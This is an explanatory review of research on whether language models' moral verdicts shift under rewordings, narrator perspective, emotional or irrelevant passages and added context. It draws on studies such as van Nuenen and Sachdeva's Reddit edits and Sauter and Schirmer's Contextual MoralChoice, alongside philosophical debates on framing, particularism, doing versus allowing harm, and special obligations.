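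Two other studies varied the narrative perspective. One, *What Did They Mean?* (2026), gave models ambiguous social situations told in the first or third person. Their replies agreed with the narrator's interpretation in 13 of 36 first-person prompts and 7 of 36 third-person prompts. First-person narration may invite agreement, but with so few prompts the difference could easily be chance.

*ABHBench* (2026) changed the model's role instead. Some prompts told the model it was an android deciding whether to shoot, while others described the same situations in the third person. The change altered models' decisions, but in different directions for different models. Perspective therefore seems likely to have some effect, but there is no good evidence that it generally makes models harsher or more lenient.

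### When the narrator pleads innocence

In one of the Reddit posts, the narrator's girlfriend often becomes very anxious after drinking caffeine. When she asked for a cup of Earl Grey, the narrator asked if she was sure and gently tried to talk her out of it. She was upset and felt judged. Three of the four models answered that no one was at fault, and the fourth blamed the girlfriend.

The self-justifying edit replaced the closing question, "Am I the asshole for questioning her decision??", with "I don't think I did anything wrong here." Three of the four models then switched from blaming no one to blaming the narrator, the opposite of what we would expect if models simply agreed with users. Claude 3.7 Sonnet now described the narrator as "paternalistic", and DeepSeek V3 wrote that the narrator had not respected her autonomy. Verdicts on this post changed unusually often. The eleven edits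 produced 26 flips out of a possible 44, and 24 of them changed whether the narrator was to blame.

Self-justification also backfired on average, raising the share of verdicts that blamed only the narrator by 1.9 percentage points. The three edits designed to help the narrator flipped 1,404 verdicts towards blaming the narrator and 938 towards clearing them. The edits designed to hurt the narrator worked as intended, and reported disapproval from friends had the largest effect, at 4.3 points.

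van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that models treat self-criticism as honest and self-defense as suspicious. That could be right, but the edits did more than add a claim of innocence. Gemini had instructions to remove contrary statements such as "Maybe I was wrong", and one edit deleted "I felt bad for blowing up". The question at the end of the tea post also showed some willingness to be corrected. A reasonable person might think slightly worse of a narrator without these signs of doubt, so part of the backfire may come from what the edits removed. Whether a narrator's attitude or their friends' opinions should affect the verdict is a separate question.

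### Fragile verdicts

Edits flip uncertain verdicts most often, as one would expect from the yes-or-no tests, where close cases also moved most. van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran 200 original posts 15 times each and measured how widely a model's verdicts were spread, using normalized entropy:

$$\text{NE} = -\frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} p_k \log p_k.$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of runs that gave verdict $k$. The score is 0 if every run gives the same verdict and 1 if all five verdicts are equally common. A two-to-one split between two verdicts scores about 0.4.

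The predicted chance that an edit would flip the verdict was 15% to 25% at a score of 0.05, depending on the model, and 35% to 55% at a score of 0.4. But the correlation between this score and the flip rate was only 0.23 for GPT-4.1, and the highest for any model was 0.49, for DeepSeek V3. Rerunning a post therefore gives some warning that its verdict is fragile, but many verdicts that look stable on a rerun will still change after an edit.

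Verdicts that blamed no one or everyone flipped most often, and verdicts that blamed only the other party flipped least often. This ordering is more trustworthy than the size of the difference, which is unclear because the paper's figures conflict. The paper gives the flip rate for "no one at fault" as 54.0% in two places and 30.2% in another, and its tables don't show which is correct. The rates it gives for the four verdicts also imply an overall flip rate of at least 18%, but it reports 12.4%.

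### Changing the instructions

van Nuenen and Sachdeva also left the posts alone and changed the instructions. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the same instructions to the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions for a model, changed 22.5%. Giving the model only the post, with no instructions at all, changed 55.0%.

They conclude that the instructions matter more than anything else they varied. This may be true, but the comparison exaggerates the effect of instructions because the two tests used different mixtures of posts. The test of instructions used equal numbers of posts from each of the four verdict categories, based on GPT-4.1's first answers. In the full set, 55.6% of posts received the most stable verdict, "the other party is at fault". Instructions would probably change fewer verdicts on a typical set of posts.

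The effect also varied by model. Moving the instructions to the system prompt changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts but only 11% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

The 55.0% figure is especially uncertain because a classifier had to sort free-text advice into five categories, and it agreed with human annotators only about half the time. It was much more accurate on the simpler question of whether the narrator was to blame, so we can be more confident about the direction of the change. The share of replies that blamed only the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. Someone who pastes a story into a chatbot without asking for a verdict will probably get much less criticism than the forced-choice results suggest.

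Reasoning before answering did little to make verdicts more consistent. With extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict under all three sets of instructions in 69.2% of cases, compared with 67.8% without it. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, did so in 61.3% of cases, compared with 58.6% for DeepSeek V3, which shares its base model. OpenAI's o3-mini was much more consistent than GPT-4.1 (78.4% compared with 58.9%), but these models differ in other ways, so reasoning may not be the cause.

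This contrasts with Huang's finding that reasoning often reduces the pull towards "yes" or "no". Perhaps reasoning helps a model give the answer that matches its view, but doesn't make a close case any less close. These reasoning models date from early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

### Emotional words and unrelated passages

Emotional language can change a model's moral judgment even when it adds only a word or two. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (Saim and Jiang, 2026) added an emotion to short descriptions of everyday acts, as in "Feeling joy, I am buying a purebred puppy". Seven models rated each act's acceptability from 1 to 7. Positive emotions generally raised the ratings and negative ones lowered them. The shifts averaged about 1.2 points in each direction for Qwen-3-8B, the most affected model, but were small for GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash.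 Human annotators showed no systematic shift.

Emotions can be relevant to a moral verdict, because taking joy in hurting someone makes the act worse. It is harder to argue that they were relevant in a second test, in which Saim and Jiang added the same emotion to reasonable and unreasonable versions of a claim. One reasonable version was expecting a boyfriend to pay for dinner on an anniversary, and an unreasonable one was expecting it after cheating on him. In up to 20% of cases, the added emotion led a model to rate the unreasonable versions above the reasonable ones.

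Unlike the other negative emotions, remorse made acts seem more acceptable. That fits the idea that the narrator in the tea case received less sympathy partly because the edit removed a sign of doubt.

In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) used passages about unrelated events. They took 30 short narratives and 30 images from collections psychologists use to study emotion. A third were pleasant, a third neutral and a third unpleasant. They left out extreme events, such as a death in the family, because these might excuse someone from their usual duties. One pleasant narrative describes a quiet Saturday breakfast. An unpleasant one describes a drunk, foul-smelling man who grabs your sleeve outside a train station. The prompt gave the narrative, then the word "Later", then the task.

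The tests covered GPT-4.1 and three small open models. In 687 clear-cut cases, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run, the models chose between two actions. For 500 everyday situations from a dataset called Norm Bank, they answered "It's good", "It's acceptable" or "It's wrong". Shaw and colleagues calculated the probability of each answer from the models' scores:

| Test and model | No passage | Pleasant | Neutral | Unpleasant |
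| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moral choice, Gemma-3-4B | 97.5% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 95.5% |
| Moral choice, Llama-3.2-3B | 96.2% | 74.0% | 75.1% | 66.0% |
| Moral choice, Qwen3-4B | 98.3% | 99.1% | 98.8% | 95.4% |
| Moral choice, GPT-4.1 | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.6% |
| "It's wrong", Gemma-3-4B | 51.3% | 33.8% | 46.7% | 99.7% |
| "It's wrong", Llama-3.2-3B | 44.2% | 47.5% | 51.7% | 75.4% |
| "It's wrong", Qwen3-4B | 56.2% | 34.6% | 43.1% | 80.7% |
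| "It's wrong", GPT-4.1 | 55.0% | 47.4% | 61.2% | 86.5% |

In the clear-cut cases, only Llama-3.2-3B changed much. Its probability of choosing the moral action fell by 30 points after unpleasant passages and by 21 points after neutral ones, so most of the drop came from adding any passage at all.

The unpleasant content mattered much more in the Norm Bank test, even for GPT-4.1. Gemma-3-4B answered "It's wrong" to almost everything, which suggests it was no longer judging the situations. It may have judged the passage instead, since the stranger in it who grabs your sleeve is doing something wrong. The passage was also in the system prompt in this test, whereas in the clear-cut cases it was in the user's message with the dilemma. Shaw and colleagues did not vary the placement separately, so placement could explain part of the difference.

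In 680 ambiguous cases, passages shifted the answer probabilities by an average of 10 to 21 points, regardless of direction. Here too, the emotional content mattered little. Neutral passages shifted GPT-4.1's probabilities by 10.2 points, and unpleasant ones by 11.4.

On 250 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, the shifts reached 28 points but had no consistent direction. With unpleasant passages, Qwen3-4B's probability of clearing the narrator and blaming the other party rose from 44% to 62%. GPT-4.1's fell from 90% to 81%, though this net change was not statistically significant. Images had weaker effects than text. In the three small models that could process images, unpleasant ones lowered the probability of the moral choice in clear-cut cases by less than 3 points.

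Larger models were not reliably more robust. In the clear-cut cases, unpleasant passages lowered Qwen3-32B's score by less than 2 points but lowered Gemma-3-27B's by 11, a bigger drop than for the much smaller Gemma in the table. Telling models to ignore irrelevant context didn't consistently help, and neither did letting Qwen3-4B reason first.

Qwen3-4B may have been predicting what a person in a bad mood would do, rather than deciding what was right. After a passage about a messy roommate, its written reasoning included the idea that "maybe the user is in a bad mood" and that this might influence the decision. The prompt used "you" for the same person in the passage and the dilemma, and ended with the question "Which of the following would you do?" This explanation doesn't work for the Norm Bank results, because that test involved judging someone else's conduct.

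### The same features, but perhaps not the same verdict

*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026) reached a more optimistic conclusion using the same 30 narratives. Its benchmark, MORPH-1K, contains 1,000 short cases about family, work, society and outsiders. Eight strong models from early 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, had to list the morally relevant features of each case. They saw each case on its own and with five kinds of noise: pleasant, neutral and unpleasant narratives, irrelevant details within the story, and an unrelated earlier conversation.

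To compare the lists, Kilov and colleagues used a model that represents each feature as a vector, a long list of numbers, so that phrases with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. They matched every feature in one list with the most similar feature in the other and averaged the results:

$$S(A \to B) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A}\max_{b \in B}\cos(a,b).$$

A score of 1 means that every feature has an exact match. The models averaged between 0.80 and 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists from unrelated cases. Noise significantly changed the number of features listed in 34 of the 40 combinations of model and noise, but Kilov and colleagues think this mostly reflects how finely the models divided the same content.

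The scores show that the models were still describing the right case. They are weaker evidence that nothing important changed, because the average can hide the loss of a single feature. Suppose a list has ten features. Nine still match at 0.86, but noise removes the tenth, whose best remaining match is 0.61. The average falls only to 0.835, even if the missing feature should have decided the case.

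Kilov and colleagues also report no scores for two sets of answers to the same clean case, so the effect of the noise is unclear. It would be almost zero if those sets scored 0.86, but noticeable if they scored 0.95.

Kilov and colleagues warn that a model giving "generic, template-like content would score as perfectly invariant". A model could get a perfect score by listing "honesty, fairness and harm" for every case, whatever the details. Their comparison with unrelated cases helps detect such a model, because it would score just as highly on those. But the comparison wouldn't catch a model that lists "family duty" for every family dispute and misses who has been doing the unpaid work.

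They present their results as contrary to those of Shaw and colleagues, but both can be right because the two studies measured different things. In both versions of the savings case, a model could identify the friend's request for secrecy and her partner's claim to know, yet change its verdict because it weighs the two differently. Shaw and colleagues found something similar on the Reddit posts, where the moral values in the models' explanations typically changed by less than 2 points while the verdict probabilities often moved much further.

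The models and prompts also differed. Shaw and colleagues mostly tested small models and made the passage part of the same story or instructions. The MORPH-1K models were much stronger, reasoned at high effort and were asked about "the following story", which separated the case from the unrelated narrative. Saim and Jiang found small shifts in GPT-5.1, which suggests that stronger models' verdicts may also be steadier, but Kilov and colleagues never asked for a verdict, so their results can't confirm this.

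## Which differences between two descriptions should change a moral verdict?

A new wording should change a moral verdict only if it gives the reader a new reason, either by changing the facts or by making an unstated fact more likely. This rule is hard to apply because wordings that look equivalent often carry slightly different information, and philosophers disagree about whether some facts, such as friendship, should count at all. Of eight possible edits to the savings case, three look irrelevant, two look relevant and three look contested.

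### The same facts, the same verdict

Most moral philosophers accept that two acts can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. If it was wrong for one bank manager to embezzle, it was wrong for any manager whose act and circumstances were exactly the same. Philosophers call this idea supervenience, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* credits the term's use in ethics to R. M. Hare.

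Hare also argued that moral judgments are universalizable, so anyone who makes one is committed to the same judgment about every relevantly similar case. According to New World Encyclopedia's *R. M. Hare*, this means describing the situation in universal terms, without proper names. "Dana may keep the secret because a friend confided in her" meets this requirement, since a friend could confide in anyone, but "because she is Dana" does not.

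Supervenience and universalizability both rule out changing a verdict because two options swapped places, since nothing about the friend or her partner has changed. But we still need to judge which differences matter, because both requirements allow a verdict to depend on irrelevant ones. Someone who favored telling the partner only on Tuesdays would satisfy supervenience, because the day of the week is a difference between the cases. They would also satisfy universalizability if they applied the rule to everyone.

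### Equivalent wordings can carry different information

Supervenience concerns the facts of a case, but a reader has only a description in words that somebody chose. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argue that this choice is often evidence about those facts. They call two wordings information equivalent if a reader can infer nothing relevant to the decision from the speaker's choice between them. "Half full" and "half empty" are logically equivalent, because each is true whenever the other is, but they are not information equivalent, because people are more likely to call a cup "half empty" if it used to be full.

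Listeners can infer a cup's earlier state from whether a speaker calls it half-full or half-empty. In an experiment that Sher and McKenzie describe in *Framing effects and rationality*, participants poured half the water from a full glass into an empty one, then were asked to put either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup" on a marked square. They were more likely to choose the originally full glass when asked for a half-empty cup than when asked for a half-full one.

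Another experiment examined how speakers choose a description. Participants rolled a die with black and white faces six times and described the result. When each color came up three times, 83% of those whose die had one black face reported the number of black rolls, compared with 36% of those whose die had five. So people tended to mention the color that had come up more often than expected.

Suppose a listener starts out thinking that black is equally likely to be the rare color or the common one. If the speaker says "black three times out of six", the probability that black is the rare color rises to

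$$\frac{0.83}{0.83 + 0.36} \approx 0.70.$$

If the speaker says "white three times out of six", the probability falls to $0.17/(0.17 + 0.64) \approx 0.21$. Both reports accurately describe the same rolls, but a rational listener should draw different conclusions from them.

A doctor who quotes a treatment's death rate instead of its survival rate may be hinting that the treatment does worse than usual. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, asked people whether a patient should be influenced by such a choice of words. Just over half thought that being influenced would be in the patient's interest, even though a pie chart had shown them that the two descriptions described the same results.

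In the savings case, a prompt could say that the friend "has lost a tenth of the savings" or that she "still has nine-tenths of the savings". The first wording suggests that somebody considers the loss serious, so a model that responds slightly more strongly to it isn't necessarily making an error. In an experiment, a researcher or a program picks the wording, so it isn't evidence of anyone's view of the loss. But the model usually can't tell that it is in an experiment, and in ordinary use a person did choose the words.

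This defense is limited because, as McKenzie and colleagues point out, the information a wording leaks must also justify the change in response. The order of two options, for example, provides almost no information about a couple's finances. A hint about the seriousness of a loss also adds very little once the prompt includes the amount in dollars, so testers can remove most of the leakage by stating the relevant background in both versions.

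The evidence is weaker for the disease problem, which offers a sure option and a gamble. Sher and McKenzie gave participants a full description of both programs, asked which they preferred, and then asked them to describe the programs to an imaginary committee. The sure option was described in terms of lives saved by 81% of those who preferred it and 48% of those who preferred the gamble. "Saved" can therefore suggest that the speaker recommends an option. But participants usually described the gamble in terms of both saving and dying, whereas each version of the original problem uses only one of these terms for both options. The result therefore doesn't show that the original wording favors either option, and McKenzie and colleagues still considered the question open in 2025.

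### Does "200 will be saved" mean "at least 200"?

A more direct challenge is that people may not read the two versions of the disease problem as describing the same outcome. Mandel (2015), in *Communicating numeric quantities in context*, argues that many people take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. On that reading, the sure option could save more than 200 people in the first version but not in the second, so it would be sensible to prefer it only in the first.

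Mandel tested this with a similar problem about 600 people in a war zone. 64% of participants said they had read the number in the sure option as "at least", 30% as "exactly" and 6% as "at most". The framing effect appeared only among those who had read it as "at least". When the sure option also gave the number who would not be saved or would not die, so that it accounted for all 600 people, "at least" readings fell to 24% and the framing effect disappeared.

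This is probably only part of the explanation. In another of Mandel's experiments, adding the word "exactly" seemed to remove the effect. Simmons and Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, repeated that experiment with about 98 people per condition instead of about 38, and found a strong framing effect even with the word added. A colleague of theirs got the same result with 250 students over two years. With exact numbers, 63% chose the sure option when it was described as saving 200 people, but only 25% chose it when it was described as letting 400 die.

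Fisher (2020) argues in *Rationalising framing effects* that even if people read the numbers as minimums, their choices are fully rational only if that reading is reasonable, and notes that the original instructions described the figures as exact scientific estimates.

Some evidence suggests that reading a number as a minimum is not just carelessness. Mandel and Kelly (2024), in *When Half Is at Least 50%*, gave people forecasts such as "It is likely that half of these civilians will survive". Those who read "half" as "at least half" were no less coherent in their other answers, and in two of three experiments they tended to be better with numbers. However, an uncertain forecast leaves more room for this reading than a figure the instructions call exact.

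A simple precaution in a moral test is to state both parts of any total. "She lost $2,000 and still has $18,000" leaves much less room for different readings than either number alone.

### Can it be reasonable to follow the frame?

Some philosophers think a person can reasonably respond to a frame even when it adds no information. Bermúdez (2022), in *Against extensionality*, gives the example of Agamemnon, the Greek king who must sacrifice his daughter before his fleet can sail to Troy. Agamemnon prefers obeying the goddess Artemis to failing his fleet, and prefers failing his fleet to murdering his daughter. He also knows that obeying Artemis and murdering his daughter are the same act.

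Bermúdez argues that these preferences can be rational. People choose between outcomes as they conceive of them, and the reasons they notice depend on how they look at the situation. Someone with a hard decision should try to notice all the relevant reasons, which means looking at it in more than one way. If each way of looking supports a different preference, Bermúdez thinks the conflicting preferences are rational because the process that produced them was rational.

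The savings case has the same structure. Staying silent both keeps a friend's confidence and helps her deceive her partner. Someone who is moved by both descriptions has understood the case better than someone who sees only one.

It doesn't follow that the verdict should depend on which description a person hears. Agamemnon can act only once, so he has to weigh the two descriptions together. Bermúdez's argument works well for mixed feelings but is too strong for verdicts. It doesn't excuse a model that favors silence when the prompt mentions confidentiality and favors telling when it mentions deception, without considering the other description. Bermúdez also separates these cases from the classic experiments, in which people typically don't realize that the two descriptions are equivalent.

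A better defense is that some cases have no single best answer. McKenzie and colleagues reject the assumption that a rational person must either prefer one option or be exactly indifferent. To adapt an example of theirs, suppose you think loyalty to your friend matters two to three times as much as fairness to her partner, but you can't be more precise. Keeping the secret scores 5 for loyalty and 5 for fairness, and telling him scores 4 and 7.5. If loyalty counts double, telling him scores higher, 15.5 to 15. If it counts triple, keeping the secret scores higher, 20 to 19.5. Your values don't determine which option is better, so you could choose differently under two wordings without making a mistake either time.

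This is plausible for close cases, so a flipped verdict on one is weak evidence of bad moral judgment. But a model that confidently recommends silence under one wording and telling under another still misleads its users, because it should have told them both times that either choice was defensible. Nor does this explanation excuse a flipped verdict when the case isn't close. If telling scored 4 and 6, keeping the secret would win whether loyalty counted double or triple.

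### Can the same fact count both ways?

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy argues that a fact can be a reason for an act in one case and a reason against it in another. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), the fact that a remark would be funny is often a reason to make it, but it can be a reason not to, or no reason at all. Dancy uses this view, called holism about reasons, to support moral particularism, which in its strongest form holds that there are no defensible moral principles. A more cautious version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* describes as more defensible, allows that there may be some but says that good moral judgment doesn't depend on them.

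The savings case shows why holism is attractive. If the loss would matter a great deal to her partner, that is normally a reason to tell him. But if he has a history of violence, it may be a reason not to, because he could hurt her. Raising the loss from $200 to $20,000 would then strengthen the case against telling him, although it usually weakens it.

Context can also remove a reason. The friend's request for secrecy is normally a reason to keep quiet. But if she asked so that she could gamble away the rest of the money, a holist could say that her request is no reason at all, rather than a reason outweighed by others.

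If this is right, no fixed list of irrelevant features will be reliable. The weather, for example, matters when someone asks whether to drive to a friend's house in a storm. Even the order of the options would matter if the user had said that she listed her favorite first. Testers have to judge in each case whether an edit is relevant and which way they expect it to move the verdict.

McKeever and Ridge, along with Väyrynen, are generalists, who think morality does rest on principles. They argue that context might change reasons in regular ways that principles could capture. A simple example is "Keep a confidence unless doing so would help someone cause serious harm." Dancy replies that holism would make any such principles "cosmic accidents", but that seems too strong, since there could be a good explanation for the exceptions.

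Other generalists build the context into the reason. On this view, the full reason for silence is that she asked and had no harmful purpose, and this combined reason always counts the same way. The risk is that reasons become so detailed that the same one hardly ever occurs twice.

In *Ethics without reasons?*, Crisp (2007) objects that Dancy's examples don't involve ultimate reasons. A remark's humor presumably matters because of something more basic, such as the pleasure it gives. Crisp also finds it hard to deny that some reasons never vary, for instance that causing a non-rational being to suffer always counts against an act.

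Crisp could well be right about this, but the fixed list would still fail, because testers mostly edit things like sums of money, requests and relationships, whose significance varies with context even on most generalist views. The dispute matters more for automation. If generalists are right, a good enough set of principles could eventually sort edits without a person checking each one, whereas particularists would expect to keep finding exceptions to any such set.

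### Acts and omissions

Many philosophers think that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* says that consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes, reject this, while almost all of their opponents accept it. If the distinction doesn't matter, there is no objection to bombing civilians when this would reduce total deaths in a war, and there should be an outcry over our failure to prevent millions of children from dying of malnutrition and disease.

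Philippa Foot defended the distinction between killing and letting die with a pair of rescues. In the first, you are driving to save five people and have to leave someone elsewhere to die. In the second, you can reach the five only by running over a person trapped on the road. One person dies and five live in both cases, but running someone over seems much worse. Foot argues that this is because the driver who runs someone over starts the sequence of events that kills them, while the other driver only fails to interrupt one.

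Warren Quinn distinguished between action and inaction instead. He argued that people's bodies would not really belong to them if others were allowed to harm them whenever this did more good overall. Fiona Woollard argues, in a related defense, that people also need some freedom to allow harm, because their bodies and possessions would hardly be their own if they had to give them up whenever someone else needed them more.

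Defenders of the distinction between doing and allowing harm disagree about exactly where the line falls. Woollard (2024), in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing*, argues that we can't work out whether the distinction matters until we know what it is, and discusses several competing accounts. One difficulty is how to classify removing a barrier against harm, such as switching off a life-support machine.

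Critics of the distinction between killing and letting die also have strong cases. James Rachels imagined two men who each stand to inherit money if a young cousin dies. One drowns the boy in the bath. The other comes in to do the same, finds him already drowning and watches. The two men seem equally bad, so Rachels concluded that the distinction has no importance in itself. Shelly Kagan, who also rejects the distinction, pointed out that this doesn't follow, because a factor can make no difference in one pair of cases and a large difference in another. We would expect the same if Dancy's holism is right.

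Psychologists who call the preference a bias often point to vaccination. Some parents refuse a vaccine even when its risks are much smaller than those of the disease. Quinn's argument gives these parents little support, because the same child faces both risks, so vaccinating doesn't harm one child to benefit others.

The preference for inaction is easiest to defend when acting would harm one person to benefit others, and much harder to defend elsewhere. Some of the omission bias that Cheung and colleagues measured is in the harder cases, since neither taking nor keeping a job that helps many people harms anyone. But scoring models' reluctance to break a moral rule for a better outcome as an error in a benchmark means siding with consequentialism.

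### Friends and strangers

Special obligations are duties we have only to particular people, such as friends, relatives and people we have made promises to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations*, consequentialism can't accommodate genuine special obligations, because they give us reasons to help our friends that other people don't share.

Samuel Scheffler argues that valuing a friendship for its own sake involves seeing your friend's needs as making special claims on you. If you gave them no more weight than a stranger's, it would be odd to say you valued the friendship. Niko Kolodny puts more emphasis on shared history. If a single act of kindness calls for some response, years of mutual care can give you a lasting reason to look after someone. Brogaard (2023) takes a narrower view in *Moral Partiality and Duties of Love*, defending special duties that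 don't derive from impartial ones but holding that only loving relationships can create them.

Impartialists think everyone's interests matter equally. They can ask why you should owe someone more just because you are related to them, and why a person should receive less help because they have few friends. The second question is serious because people with few friends often need help most.

Impartialists can support loyalty in practice. *The special obligations objection* (Chappell and Meissner, 2023) examines how far utilitarianism can accommodate it. The usual argument is that people know their friends' needs well and that everyone benefits from friendships in which they can rely on each other. Defenders of special obligations reply that this gives the wrong reason for loyalty. In an example from Michael Stocker, a friend visits you in hospital and says he came purely out of duty. Most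 people would feel that something was missing, and they would probably feel the same if he said he came to increase total happiness.

Both sides can therefore agree that a friend's secret usually deserves more protection than a stranger's. They disagree about how much more, which matters most when someone else has a strong claim, as the partner does in the savings case. A model could treat all its users impartially and still tell one of them that she owes her friend something extra, because the friendship is hers, not the model's.

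### Sorting eight edits to the savings case

The baseline is the version in which your friend has lost $200. An edit to it is irrelevant if it gives no reason to change the verdict or its strength, and relevant if it clearly gives one. The edit is contested if informed people disagree about whether it gives such a reason, or if the wording leaves the facts too unclear to tell.

| Edit | Placing | Reason |
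| --- | --- | --- |
| Reverse the order of the options | Irrelevant | The facts are the same, and the order gives no hint about them |
| "She lost the money" becomes "the money was lost by her" | Irrelevant | The event and the person responsible are the same |
| The story moves from first to third person | Irrelevant | What is right for you is right for anyone in the same position |
| The loss rises from $200 to $20,000 | Relevant | The partner has a stronger claim to know |
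| The partner has a history of violence | Relevant | Telling him could put your friend in danger |
| "Not mention the loss" becomes "conceal the loss" | Contested | "Conceal" may imply active deception, and people disagree about how much that matters |
| The friend becomes a stranger | Contested | Partialists and impartialists give the relationship different weight |
| Your other friends think you should tell him | Contested | Their opinion doesn't make telling right, but it may be evidence |

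The three irrelevant edits stay irrelevant only if the tester makes them carefully. "The money was lost" is also in the passive voice, but it leaves out who lost it, so a reader might reasonably blame the friend less. McKenzie and colleagues note that even a choice between active and passive can carry information, though that information seems unlikely to affect the verdict here.

Changing a first-person account to the third person is riskier to treat as irrelevant. A reader may trust a neutral report more than a story told by someone with a stake in it, and the rewrite can easily change other things too, as van Nuenen and Sachdeva's point-of-view edits did. The change should not affect the verdict if both versions contain the same facts and the model is told to accept them as true.

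Which way a relevant edit should move the verdict depends on the version of the case. If a tester combined the two relevant edits, a model whose verdict moved towards silence could be reasoning well, because a larger loss may count against telling a violent partner.

It is hard to say whether other people's opinions should change a verdict, because we do learn about morality from each other. If the narrator's friends have known the couple for years, their view may reflect facts missing from the prompt. If they know only what is in the prompt, their view adds much less, although disagreement from sensible people is still some reason for doubt. The persuasion edits to the Reddit posts rarely made clear what the friends knew, so a small shift in the verdict wasn't obviously a mistake.

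Adding detail can move an edit out of the contested group. If both versions say that you will stay silent but won't lie when asked, "conceal" adds little except disapproval, and the verdict should stay the same. If one version says that you will hide a bank statement from the partner, the conduct has changed. Most people would then see a reason to judge silence more harshly, and even a consequentialist might, since the partner would probably find it harder to trust either of you if he found out.

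## Do models respond to stakes, relationships and context?

Language models respond, usually in the expected direction, when a case includes an added benefit, a vividly suffering victim or a family member. In the largest test, each of these additions typically made a model 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break a moral rule. It is less clear how much of this is a response to new facts, because some edits changed the wording of the case more than its facts.

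### Adding context to 302 dilemmas

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, built a dataset called Contextual MoralChoice. They started with 680 ambiguous two-action dilemmas from an existing collection and kept those in which exactly one action breaks a rule such as "Do not kill". GPT-4o then wrote up to three new versions of each remaining dilemma, and the researchers reviewed them by hand.

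In one dilemma, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. The consequentialist version adds that the killing could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes. The emotional version adds a recording of the hostages screaming and pleading. The relational version makes the hostages your own family. Not every change suited every dilemma, so the 302 original dilemmas have 269 consequentialist, 138 emotional and 178 relational versions.

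Each of 22 models answered every version 60 times, at a temperature of 1. The prompts used three forms of the question and both orders of the options, so a pull towards one label or position should largely cancel out. If $p(x)$ is the model's probability of breaking the rule in the original dilemma $x$, and $p(v(x))$ is the probability in the new version, the contextual preference shift is

$$\text{CPS}^{(v)}(x) = p(v(x)) - p(x).$$

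Suppose a model's answers favor killing the gang leader in 12 of 60 runs of the original dilemma and 18 of 60 when the hostages are family. The shift is $0.30 - 0.20 = 0.10$, or 10 percentage points. Chance could easily produce a difference that large in a single dilemma. But it raises the rate in some dilemmas and lowers it in others, so its effects mostly cancel when Sauter and Schirmer average the shifts over a hundred or more dilemmas.

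### What moved the models

In the original dilemmas, 19 of the 22 models mostly kept the rule. All three additions moved nearly every model towards breaking it. The table gives the average shifts in percentage points, with human results for comparison. The model figures come from the 108 dilemmas that have all three versions, and the human figures come from 20 dilemmas.

| Group | Stated benefits | Vivid suffering | Closeness |
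| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI (4 models) | 10.1 | 8.2 | 6.7 |
| Anthropic (3) | 7.7 | 7.2 | 5.8 |
| Meta (4) | 8.4 | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| Alibaba (4) | 12.9 | 5.8 | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek (3) | 9.5 | 6.9 | 7.2 |
| Mistral and derivatives (4) | 13.0 | 6.9 | 4.5 |
| All 22 models | 10.4 | 6.5 | 5.3 |
| People | 8.3 | 10.5 | 12.2 |

Reasoning first made little difference in the two models that Sauter and Schirmer checked, except that Qwen3-8B's response to stated benefits fell from 17.5 to 11.6 points.

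Sensitivity rose in newer models from Meta and DeepSeek but fell in newer ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. GPT-5.1, the newest OpenAI model in the test, shifted by only 5.3 points for benefits, 3.7 for suffering and 4.7 for closeness. The tests are from November 2025 and the trend is based on seven proprietary models, so it may not have continued.

A smaller shift also doesn't necessarily mean that a model is less sensitive to context. The newer proprietary models gave more decisive answers, which leave less room for a shift, as in the yes-or-no tests.

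Sauter and Schirmer conclude that sensitivity is independent of how strictly a model keeps the rules in the original cases. They plotted each model's average probability of breaking the rule after an addition against its average before, and could not rule out a slope of 1, which would mean that strict and lenient models shift equally. With only 22 models, failing to rule out a slope of 1 is weak evidence of independence. For the emotional versions, the estimated slope was 0.87 (uncertainty range 0.72 to 1.02). If the slope were 0.87, a model that originally broke the rule 20% of the time would shift by about 9 percentage points, and one that originally broke it 50% of the time would shift by 5 or 6.

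### The comparison with people

In the human survey, 132 participants each saw one version of each of the 20 dilemmas. Their judgments shifted most when the people affected were close to them and least when the text spelled out the benefits, whereas the benefits had the largest effect on most models. The human order is uncertain because the ranges overlap, at 5 to 19 points for closeness and 4 to 13 for benefits. The instructions also told participants to go with their gut feeling, which Sauter and Schirmer think may favor emotion and relationships over calculation. Most participants were European and under 35.

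The models' averages come from a broader set of dilemmas, but this probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The survey covered the rules against killing, taking away freedom and breaking the law, and the rule to do one's duty. On all the dilemmas about these rules, the models' shifts average 9.5 points for benefits, 7.4 for suffering and 5.8 for closeness. So models responded about as much as people did to benefits, but only about half as much to closeness.

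Some individual cases show larger gaps between people and models. When the text stressed a patient's agony, people became more willing to accept assisted death, but most models did not. In another case, where a military order told the narrator to stand down while civilians were in danger, all three additions moved people a lot and hardly moved the models, perhaps because training teaches models to follow explicit instructions. But when the text described the harm that banning a controversial social media user would prevent, people shifted moderately, while some models reversed their answer completely.

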